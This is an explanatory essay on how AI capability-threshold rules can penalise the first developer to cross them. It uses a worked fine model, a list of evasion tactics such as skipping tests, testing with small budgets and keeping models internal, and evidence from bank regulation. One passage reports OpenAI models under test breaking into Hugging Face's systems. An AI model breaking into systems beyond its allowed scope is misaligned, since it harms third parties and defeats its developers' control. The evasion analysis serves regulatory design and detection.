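# Avoiding a first-mover penalty when the first AI developer crosses a capability threshold

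## What a capability threshold rule is and how it can penalise the first developer

A capability threshold rule imposes extra duties when an advanced AI model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. An example is the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. The rule may be a law or a company's own policy, and the duties range from informing a regulator to keeping the model off the market. They fall on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the United States has five to ten such companies.

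The few firms involved reach a given capability at different times, so one of them crosses the threshold first. If the rule burdens that firm more than those that cross later, the extra burden is a first-mover penalty. A developer that expects this penalty has reasons to test less, report late, keep the model in-house or let a rival go first. Each of these deprives the public of the early warning the rule is meant to provide.

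Companies began to adopt such rules voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published company policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting its development. Some legislatures have since begun to require large developers to publish their thresholds.

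### Between training and release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages a model passes through before a customer can use it. In pre-training, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model absorbs general knowledge from enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, staff alternate between further training and tests until the model performs as they want. They then join it to filters, tools and an interface, and deploy it either externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for the company's own use. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, so a model may be writing code or helping to train its successor well before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

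The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm. The ideal experiment usually can't be run. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that, for a biological weapon, it would mean asking people without expertise to produce and release a pathogen with the model's help, and comparing them with a control group that had no model. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, far more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't do the real task, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Some companies therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the model is close to having the dangerous ability.

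Testers can measure cyber ability more directly, though the result still depends heavily on how much effort they put in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects scores from a test in which a model must take over a practice corporate network in 32 steps. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete the whole attack, on a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten in an evaluation reported that April, and in six out of ten in a later one. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Scores also rise with the budget, by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens,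 with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a small token budget can therefore honestly record a zero for a model that would succeed with a larger one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

A rule turns these uncertain results into duties through what the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer waits until they are. The duties are commonly of four kinds:

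- reporting the result to a regulator or the public;
- adding safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the model;
- letting outsiders test it;
- observing a hold, a period in which the developer may not release the model or may not use it for further development.

One policy can attach different duties to different levels. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misuse to be in place before deployment at the level it calls High. At the level it calls Critical, they must be in place during development, regardless of release plans.

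### Four events that rules run together

"Reaching the threshold" can involve at least four events, though people who discuss these rules tend to treat them as one. The model crosses the threshold when it acquires the ability, whether or not anyone has tested for it. The developer knows of the crossing once its staff have evidence of it, reports it by telling someone outside the company, and releases the model by making it available to outsiders. Months can separate these events, and some may never happen. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if governments lack visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

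Suppose a developer, Alder, is some weeks ahead of its rival, Birch. In March, during training, Alder's model becomes able to break into well-defended company networks. Alder's testers confirm this in April, and Alder tells the regulator in May and plans to release the model in June. Suppose also that the rule imposes a single duty, a hold until outside testers finish their work, and the only open question is which event triggers it.

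If the duty takes effect only when a model is released, Alder can test thoroughly and report candidly without triggering it, so long as the model stays in-house. Alder may also use the model freely in-house, including to build the next one. That is tolerable if the danger comes from strangers misusing the model, but it is a serious gap if the dangerous ability is automating AI research, because the danger then comes from internal use.

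If the duty begins when a developer reports, Alder has a reason to delay its report past May. Its best course is to withhold its April results until Birch has reported and gone through the process.

If a developer's duties begin when it learns that its model has crossed the threshold, Alder gains by never making the April discovery. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company can avoid such a discovery, including putting little effort into drawing out dangerous abilities, skipping the relevant tests, and giving outside testers a weaker version of the model. To outsiders, several of these look much like ordinary haste. A knowledge trigger also discourages written records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, and argues that without a duty to document, developers have an incentive to suppress the evidence.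 A variant that starts the duty when a developer cannot rule out a crossing works better, because skipping tests no longer avoids the duty and only good evidence lifts it. Several developers applied heightened safeguards on this basis in 2025. The variant depends on someone other than the developer judging whether the evidence is good.

The remaining option is to apply the rule from the date of the crossing itself. Ignorance is then no excuse, so Alder has reason to test early and often, provided that someone can later show that the crossing happened in March. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone could. They argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to ascertain, and that sometimes there may be no fact of the matter until training is over. A regulator that cannot date the crossing will fall back on the date when Alder knew of it or reported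 it, which again gives Alder reasons not to know.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law that covered companies based on the dangerous properties of their models would create "quite perverse incentives" against investigating and disclosing those properties. They would rather cover firms by size, for example any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They accept that a wider regime may include some requirements about model properties, but object to using those properties to decide which companies the law covers. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, likewise notes that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do in order to meet regulatory standards. Both claims are plausible predictions based on incentives, which are weaker evidence than a documented case of concealment.

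Which developer crossed a threshold first can depend on whose policy is used. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI's published policy contained two cyber thresholds, while Anthropic's contained none because a February 2026 revision had dropped the category. Mythos Preview therefore triggered no cyber commitment under Anthropic's policy, even though it scored better on the practice network. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold with a shared measuring procedure, partly because a company whose triggers are stricter or easier to check faces pressure to match laxer rivals. Without a shared standard of this kind, the penalty falls on the first developer that anyone counts as having crossed, which may be the one with the most demanding policy.

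### What the penalty consists of

A rule creates a first-mover penalty when it burdens the first developer more than later ones, so even a very burdensome rule may not create one. If every developer that crosses the threshold faces a hold of the same length, all release dates move back equally and their order stays the same. The penalty appears when Birch's hold is shorter than Alder's, or when Birch avoids the hold because it doesn't test, doesn't report or isn't covered by the rule.

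A developer weighs the penalty against the first-mover advantage, the commercial or technical gain from reaching a capability before rivals, apart from any rule. Much of this advantage depends on the lead, the number of days between one developer's release of a capability and its nearest rival's. The penalty can do harm even when the advantage is large enough that developers still want to have the capability first. Reporting it first brings in no customers, so a developer that can escape the penalty by keeping quiet, and still enjoy the advantage, will do so. A rule can therefore make the race less visible without slowing it.

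Developers say they worry about falling behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company slowing alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which all would do better by holding back together, but each gains by pressing on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, though this is his account of his own firm.

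All of this testimony concerns slowing down by choice. But an individual trigger, a rule that imposes duties only on the developer that crossed the threshold, forces that developer into the same position. Some companies protect themselves in advance with a competitor clause, a passage in a safety policy that ties the company's safeguards to what rivals do. OpenAI, for instance, takes other actors' behaviour into account through "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what is already available elsewhere.

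The penalty has three parts, and they call for different treatment.

**The direct burden** is the money, staff and time that the duties require. It is heavier for the first developer, which needs safeguards that nobody has built yet. Anthropic has said that its security and testing teams, among others, had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's own standard by the time its models required it. A later developer can hire people who have done the work before, or copy published methods. Only the first developer's extra burden counts towards the penalty, because the rule places the rest on every developer that crosses the threshold.

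**The attention that follows disclosure** comes from reporters, legislators, customers and litigants, and no statute determines how much a developer receives. A security incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how it can concentrate on one company. OpenAI's models, while under test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that dismissing the episode as one company's failure would be a mistake, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The parallel is imperfect because the breach was an accident, not a reported threshold crossing, but a developer weighing disclosure can still learn from it that the first company in the news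 may become identified with a problem that several firms share.

The rest of the penalty comes from **what rivals learn for free**. They learn that the capability is possible, so money they spend pursuing it is less likely to be wasted. They also learn what the regulator will accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first developer to face a regulator therefore has to establish which tests and safeguards are enough, through argument, delay and perhaps failed attempts, and the next developer can point to the result. Society benefits when this safety knowledge spreads, but the developer that paid for it has helped its competitors and, under an individual trigger, has also given them time to catch up.

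### Three remedies, and where the evidence comes from

Under simultaneous application, a duty begins for all covered developers on the same date, so none carries it alone. According to Fortune, the companies themselves want this from government. A grace period delays enforcement after a developer crosses the threshold or a rule is adopted, which gives the first developer time to prepare. A sector-wide trigger goes furthest, because one developer's crossing creates duties for all. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a demanding version in which a developer whose model fails dangerous-capability evaluations pauses certain research. Other developers are notified and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper names antitrust law as a particular obstacle, since competitors may break it by agreeing to pause their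 work.

The AI field has only a few years of experience with capability threshold rules, while drug, device and bank regulation have decades of records on who goes first and what disadvantages they face. Regulators of drugs and medical devices keep dated files of applications and approvals, so researchers can compare the first product of its kind with its followers. Bank supervisors have watched firms meet new requirements on a common date or in stages according to size. People in AI already borrow from these fields. In June 2026 Amodei called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI regulation at its current stage, and in September he cited the supervisors who work inside banks when he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

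Drug rules apply primarily to a product, as Ball and Ramakrishnan observe, while many bank rules apply to the firm and its continuing activities. A threshold rule for AI does some of both, since a model triggers it and a company has to comply. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, whereas frontier AI changes within months. A delay that takes up a small part of a drug maker's time alone on the market could use up an AI developer's whole lead, so the direction of an effect found in drug records is more likely to hold for AI than its size.

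## Estimating how the penalty changes testing, reporting and release

Whoever drafts a threshold rule can estimate how strongly it discourages developers from reporting that they have crossed the threshold. The estimate depends on how much reporting would cost the developer, the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported crossing, and the fine that follows. The figures below are invented to show the method.

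Alder and Birch, the two developers from the earlier example, now have a third competitor, Cedar. Alder crosses the threshold on day 0, Birch on day 90 and Cedar on day 180. Without a rule, each would release its model on the day it crosses, so Alder's lead is 90 days. Each day of delay costs Alder $3 million because it starts selling a day later. If the delay also shortens its lead, Alder loses another $7 million in business it would have won during a day as the only seller, for a total of $10 million.

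Suppose the rule imposes a 60-day hold on release. If the hold applies only to Alder, Alder releases on day 60 and Birch still releases on day 90, so Alder's lead shrinks to 30 days and the hold costs it $600 million. If Birch and Cedar face the same hold after they cross the threshold, Birch releases on day 150, Alder's lead stays at 90 days, and Alder loses $180 million. The first-mover penalty is the difference, $420 million. Alder would lose the other $180 million under any rule with a hold of this length.

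### When reporting pays

Call the cost of reporting C, the chance that the regulator discovers a concealed crossing p, and the fine F. A developer that reports pays C for certain. A developer that conceals pays nothing if its luck holds. If the regulator finds out, it pays the fine and also C, because it then has to serve the hold anyway. The expected cost of concealment is therefore p(C + F), and reporting pays when

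C ≤ p(C + F), which rearranges to F ≥ C(1 − p)/p.

This is a special case of a result in law and economics. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that people who have done something harmful will report it only if the certain sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction for concealment multiplied by the chance of an examination. Applied to Alder, the condition gives these minimum fines:

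| Who serves the 60-day hold | Cost to Alder of reporting (C) | Smallest sufficient fine at p = 0.3 | Smallest sufficient fine at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder alone | $600 million | $1,400 million | $150 million |
| Every developer that crosses | $180 million | $420 million | $45 million |

Spreading the hold across all developers cuts the necessary fine by 70 per cent, whatever the chance of discovery. Raising that chance from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the necessary fine by almost 90 per cent. With both changes, a fine about one-thirtieth as large is enough.

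Legislators usually set the maximum fine but not the rate of discovery, so it helps to calculate the rate that a given fine requires. Reporting pays if p is at least C/(C + F). Under a maximum fine of $100 million, the regulator would have to discover 86 per cent of concealed crossings if Alder alone serves the hold, and 64 per cent if everyone does. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the offender's wealth limits the fine. A frontier developer's wealth would cover any fine in the table, so the statute is more likely to be the binding limit.

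Their main recommendation is harder to apply here. They would lower the sanction for people who report until it equals the expected sanction for people who conceal. Offenders then come forward but are just as willing to offend as before, and the authority saves the expense of finding them. A regulator can discount a fine this way, but Alder's main penalty is the hold, which exists to give testers time. Shortening the hold to encourage reports would give up some of the protection that the reports are for. Sharing the hold lowers C without reducing the testing time.

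### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a developer caught concealing bears the full cost of the hold, which overstates the developer's loss if the concealment is discovered late. Suppose Alder releases on day 0 without reporting and the regulator finds out on day 200, when all three models are on sale. A hold can no longer take away the 90 days Alder spent alone on the market. If the late hold cost Alder nothing, the fine would have to be C/p, or $2,000 million at p = 0.3 and $750 million at p = 0.8. The required fine will usually lie between these figures and the ones in the table, so the table's figures are minimums.

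The condition also ignores what competitors learn from a report. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publication prompts defenders to act, for example by patching software, but a competitor also sees the warning and decides whether to make its next investment sooner. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the competitor has reason to infer that the laboratory is well along. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so it withholds its evidence more often than a less advanced one. Because the competitor knows this, it treats a published warning as somewhat weaker evidence that the laboratory is advanced, and over a wide range of conditions it speeds up only some of the time.

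In the model, a larger reward for reporting produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to set off a chase. Over the same range of rewards, the overall chance of a chase rises with the square of what the laboratory gains by reporting. The competitor's estimate of how advanced the typical reporting laboratory is stays constant, so an official who monitored only the number and technical content of reports would think the policy was succeeding. A fine for concealment should have a similar effect, because it also makes reporting more attractive than silence. Ding finds that warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance when that reduction is the laboratory's only reward for reporting, but this result is not guaranteed when someone else pays for the report.

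This is theory, with little data to support it so far. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That contest was over mathematics and involved no safety report, but it suggests how fast a rival can act on news of progress.

In the example, if Alder's report leads Birch to release 20 days sooner, Alder loses 20 days of lead at $7 million a day, or $140 million. The cost of reporting rises from $600 million to $740 million if the hold applies only to Alder, and from $180 million to $320 million if it applies to everyone. At p = 0.3, the fines needed rise to about $1,730 million and $750 million. An equal hold still lowers the cost of reporting, but it doesn't reduce the $140 million, which depends on who learns of the report and when.

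Other omissions can raise or lower the fine needed. A company that dislikes risk will prefer the certain cost of reporting to a gamble, so it will report at a lower fine than the condition requires. A company that thinks it is unlikely to be caught will need a higher one. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of enforcement theory lists further complications, including mistakes by the authority, repeat offending, social norms and offenders' poor knowledge of the odds. The decision also belongs to particular managers, who may fear for their own careers or legal position more than for the company's money. The calculation is still useful, but a drafter should run it with a range of values for p and C, and distrust any rule that works only with favourable ones.

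### Six ways round the rule, and how each might show

A developer that decides reporting would hurt it too much seldom needs to lie about a test result. It has at least six other options, most of them legal under a loosely drafted rule, and each leaves different evidence.

Alder's simplest option is **not to test**, and a fine for concealment can strengthen the incentive to choose it. Suppose Alder thinks there is an even chance that a thorough test would reveal a crossing, and that the law does not punish ignorance. With no fine and p at 0.3, Alder would conceal a bad result at an expected cost of $180 million, so the expected cost of testing is $90 million. With a fine of $1,400 million, Alder would report the bad result and pay $600 million, so the expected cost of testing rises to $300 million, more than three times as much.

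*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds the same tension in a model of ordinary consumer products. Compulsory disclosure is better for information firms already have, because consumers can use it. But firms gather more information when they are allowed to withhold bad results, and the extra information can be valuable enough to make voluntary disclosure the better policy. A reporting duty for AI therefore needs to be paired with either a testing duty or the trigger described earlier, which applies until a developer can rule out a crossing.

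One sign an outsider can look for is a category of test that appeared in the documents for a company's last model but is missing for the new one. Another is scores taken only with the safeguards on, since they don't distinguish a weak model from a strong one behind good filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing results both with and without the safeguards. Changing the definition of a crossing after the scores arrive is also grounds for suspicion. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting the threshold while designing the test, so that nobody debates it once results are in.

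**Testing late** is harder to criticise, because no developer tests continuously. The buffers mentioned earlier are meant to cover the gaps between tests. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set them either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of the effort that has gone into training. If a developer publishes its buffer and the dates of its tests, an outsider can check whether training continued after a new test was due. Otherwise, the main sign is a long gap between the last full round of tests and the release, or test results published weeks after the product.

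Some late discoveries are innocent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a system that reliably supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. One such discovery is weak evidence of deliberate delay, but a company that always makes them after losing its lead may be putting off testing or reporting to avoid the penalty.

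**Keeping the model internal** avoids most outside attention. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that internal use generates none of the user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that a public release does. Companies also tend to run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider access to their own code and computers, so the internal version may be more dangerous than the public one.

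If Alder kept its model internal for the whole 90 days of its lead, it would lose $900 million, more than the hold would have cost. That makes sense only if the model is very valuable in-house, for instance because it speeds up work on its successor, or if reporting would also have stopped that internal work. Many in the field think it will be worthwhile for models that can do AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 per cent expected a public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and participants were considering ordinary commercial motives as well as regulation.

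Participants in the same interviews said evidence might come from leaks by insiders and from the industry's habit of boasting about what its models can do. One expected companies to withhold their largest models and sell smaller ones trained from them, so a cheap product that is surprisingly good for its size may be a sign of a stronger unreleased model. These sources are much less useful than direct disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies describe the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. A regulator could then compare those models with the ones on sale.

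A developer that releases a model scoring just below the threshold may have removed the dangerous ability, in which case the rule has worked. Or it may have lowered only the score, by testing with a small budget, leaving out tools that customers will add within a week, or picking the easier of two tests. If the score rises well past the threshold when someone else repeats the test with more effort, that is a sign that the developer lowered only the score. Several models from one company that all score just below the threshold would be stronger evidence than one.

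A developer may also **rush to release before a start date**. Suppose the hold applies only to models released after a certain day, and that day falls ten days before Alder expects to be ready. Finishing eleven days early would then save Alder $600 million, and the easiest way to do that is to cut the end of the testing schedule. Outsiders would see releases cluster in the last weeks before the date, with shorter test periods than usual and a run of corrections afterwards. The strength of the temptation depends on how the start date is set and which models are exempt.

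Finally, a developer may **wait for a rival to go first**. This is attractive when leads are short and the second developer to cross escapes the hold. With a lead of 90 days, waiting for Birch would cost Alder $900 million, so Alder does better to go first and accept the $600 million cost of the hold. With a lead of 20 days, waiting would cost only $200 million. The two choices cost the same when the lead is 60 days, the length of the hold. An individual trigger therefore encourages waiting most in a close race, where the rival is likely to be making the same calculation, so both may withhold their results for some time. The visible sign would be a period without reports, followed by several within days of each other. Companies that use similar methods and chips may also cross at about the same time by coincidence, so the dates on the underlying test records are better evidence of waiting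 than the dates of the announcements. For example, records showing that Birch's tests found a crossing a month before Alder reported one would show that Birch was waiting.

### How banks behave near a regulatory line

Nobody has enough data to say how often AI developers do any of these things. Banking is a better-documented case of firms that can anticipate crossing a regulatory threshold. The Dodd–Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, accept examination by a new consumer protection agency, and charge merchants lower fees on debit cards. At $50 billion, the Act added further requirements, including stricter ones on capital and ready cash. A bank just under either threshold could avoid the next set of duties by not growing.

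Many banks appear to have kept their assets below $10 billion after the Dodd-Frank Act. *Fear of $10 Billion*, by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), examines every quarterly observation of a bank with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. In the roughly five years before the Act, 48 per cent of these observations were under $10 billion, about what an even spread would give. In the five years after, 77 per cent were. The ranges from $7 billion to $9 billion and from $11 billion to $13 billion showed no such shift. Banks just below $10 billion also became less likely to grow past it. Before the Act, about 15 per cent of them crossed that line and stayed above it for the next year, compared with 7 per cent afterwards.

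Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted banks within 20 per cent of a threshold on either side. The average ratio of banks just below to banks just above rose from 1.2 before the crisis to 3.3 in 2015–2017 around $10 billion, and from 1.6 to 2.4 around $50 billion. As a check, they did the same at $25 billion, where no new duties began, and the ratio stayed at 1.4. The $50 billion result is based on very few banks, on average about three below the threshold and two above. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence either way at that level, also because there were so few banks.

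Stronger evidence comes from a change in the thresholds. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each with a smaller step up in requirements than the old one. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, compared bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. The crowding under $50 billion eased, and the rate at which banks grew past that size roughly doubled. New crowding appeared under $100 billion and, less clearly, under $250 billion, though several banks still crossed both thresholds. A preference for round numbers would not explain why the crowding shifted when the thresholds changed.

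The regulatory cost that caused this crowding was small. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated it from the crowding itself, using about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019. They treat regulation as a tax on profits that jumps at each line. Banks whose natural size is slightly above a line shrink to avoid the tax, while those far above it pay because shrinking would cost them more. The researchers infer the size of the tax from the natural size of the largest bank that still finds it worth shrinking.

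They estimate the tax at 0.41 per cent of annual profits at the $10 billion line, with a further 0.11 per cent at $50 billion. For banks with average profits, that comes to roughly $660,000 a year at $10 billion and $4.16 million at $50 billion. Under their formula, even this modest tax would make a bank shrink to $10 billion if it would otherwise have grown to as much as about $11 billion. A firm close to its ideal size loses very little profit by being slightly smaller, so a small saving is enough to make it shrink. Alder's situation is far more extreme, because a hold on Alder alone would destroy $600 million of a lead worth $900 million.

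Alvero and colleagues also found that banks usually estimated their regulatory costs to be much larger than their behaviour implied. A regulator that asks developers for the value of C should expect the same bias.

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks near the threshold also expanded their lending more slowly and charged companies higher interest. But most banks eventually crossed it. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion and then sped up to cross it, mainly by buying other banks. They bought larger and riskier targets than usual. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. *What Explains Bank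 Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026) reports a similar split over a longer period. Sixty-one banks that began below $10 billion in 2010 had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, most of them with the help of acquisitions, while others held back.

If AI developers behave in the same way, a threshold will more often delay a crossing than prevent it, and the crossing may then come as one large jump. That would undermine a rule meant to give early warning, because a large jump leaves less time to prepare than a series of small steps.

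Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2018), in *Competition and complementarities in retail banking*, compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold for the cap on debit card fees and, contrary to the general picture, found that the affected banks did not strategically avoid it. These banks recovered more than 90 per cent of the lost income by raising the fees on customers' accounts, so the cap gave them little to avoid. The cap was also only one of the duties that began at $10 billion, and the banks it affected were already above the line, whereas most of the crowding involves banks approaching from below. The two sets of findings may therefore be compatible. For AI, they suggest that a developer has less reason to dodge a duty if it can pass the cost on to customers. It can recover at least part of its spending on safeguards through prices, but probably not sixty days of lost lead.

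### Why a capability is harder to check than a balance sheet

Bank researchers could do this work because banks publicly report their total assets in dollars every quarter on standard forms. Alvero and colleagues note that the stress-test requirement uses a four-quarter average and the debit-fee cap uses the year-end figure, but anyone can calculate both from the same filings. A banking group cannot avoid the $10 billion threshold by splitting itself into several small banks, because the test applies to the whole group. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, a review of such thresholds, says that asset size makes regulation objective and transparent, but warns that a single cut-off produces "cliff" effects like those described above.

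Unlike a bank's assets, a dangerous capability has no standard unit of measurement, and test scores depend on the effort put into the test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* therefore recommends treating scores as lower bounds. The thresholds are often vague too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that they can be fairly abstract, and that turning one into a set of tests takes an enormous amount of work on how an attacker would use the model. Two competent testers may therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

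Avoidance therefore affects the public differently in AI than in banking. A bank has to be smaller to stay under the $10 billion threshold. Liberty Street Economics suggests that this could be a benefit at the higher thresholds, where size is itself a source of danger, and quotes Jeremy Stein, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, on using capital requirements as a kind of tax on bigness. A developer can stay under a capability threshold by using a weaker test, without making its model any less dangerous.

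The statistical method also fails because there are too few firms. Crowding is detectable at the $10 billion threshold because dozens of banks are near it, but the evidence is already weak at $50 billion. With only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, a few scores just below a threshold could easily be due to chance. A regulator would have to examine each case directly by repeating the tests with a larger budget, reading the original records and interviewing the staff who ran the tests.

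All of this lowers p, the chance of discovery. A value of 0.8 might be reasonable for something that appears in public filings, but even 0.3 may be too high for an unreleased model. At p = 0.1, the fine needed to make Alder report would be $5,400 million if it served the hold alone and $1,620 million if every developer served it. Few legislatures would set fines that large, so a rule that covers unreleased models has to rely mainly on better detection, such as through outside evaluators and protection for staff who speak up.

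## Deciding how much extra burden the first developer should carry

A drafter who has estimated the penalty still has to decide how much of it to remove. There are good arguments for removing all of it, but also for leaving the first developer some extra burden, because it is the one with the dangerous model and it usually profits from being first.

### Why the first developer might carry more

On day 0 Alder's model can break into well-defended networks, and no rival's model can do so for the next 90 days. During that time, a rule that binds only Alder covers the whole danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that the danger comes only from the leader. In their analysis, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The chance of a disaster depends only on how far the more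 capable firm has moved ahead of that knowledge, so a firm that is behind can develop at full speed without adding to the risk. In the more cautious of the outcomes they study, a leader that is ahead of safety knowledge pauses while the follower catches up, and eventually both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Their assumption favours a narrow rule because it leaves out the risk added by a second dangerous model, which in practice gives thieves a second target.

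Birch and Cedar have no dangerous model to hold back or put safeguards on. Imposing the requirements on them before they cross the threshold would cost them money and do little to benefit the public.

Alder can also afford the burden. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several sources of first-mover advantage: early users supply data that improves the model, customers find it hard to leave a product that has learned their habits, and better internal models help a company develop the next one faster. In the running example, even if Alder serves the hold alone, it ends up $300 million better off than if it had waited for Birch. On this view, the rule takes part of a gain that Alder would otherwise keep.

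Taking back some of the benefit of being first may also slow the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that competitors tend to accelerate when that benefit exceeds the risks they perceive in hurrying. When the perceived costs exceed the benefit, cooperation becomes more stable, though some competitors may still accelerate. The competitors in the paper are countries, so the result applies to companies only by analogy.

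Finally, the first review of a new capability will probably contain mistakes. If the regulator starts with one developer, those mistakes affect only that developer, and the regulator can correct them before the next one crosses the threshold. Applying an untried procedure to every developer would expose the whole industry to the same mistakes.

### Why the extra burden can backfire

The most immediate objection is that Alder has more reason to conceal its crossing when it serves the hold alone. As the reporting condition showed, the fine needed to make Alder report is then more than three times as large.

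Burdening the leader may also let a less careful developer take the lead. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considers several developers that each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions strengthen a developer's product and improve its chance of winning, but beyond some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of that catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. A developer that is more careful than at least one rival therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. If Alder's hold lets a less careful Birch take the lead, Alder loses its market and the danger is not reduced.

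Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar problem over time. In one of their examples, a small leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and its payoff falls by about 1.5 per cent. It would prefer to slow down if it expected the rival to do the same. Over a middle range of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

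Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before rivals see each other's progress stays below a certain limit. A penalty that persuades developers to keep models in-house would lengthen that delay, and so could undermine restraint even among developers that want it.

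The remaining objection is that followers use the pioneer's safety work for free. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a related case in which one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the model's maker does less safety work when it knows the specialist has to meet the standard anyway. A well-chosen standard for both can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without fear that the other will do nothing.

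Laufer and colleagues' work is only loosely comparable to the case of Alder and Birch. The two companies they study share revenue, and in their analysis a rule that applies only to the AI model's maker, which moves first, never reduces safety. Their work supports the general point that a duty on one company can let another do less, but it doesn't show that burdening the first developer makes AI less safe.

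### When developers rush to release and when they wait

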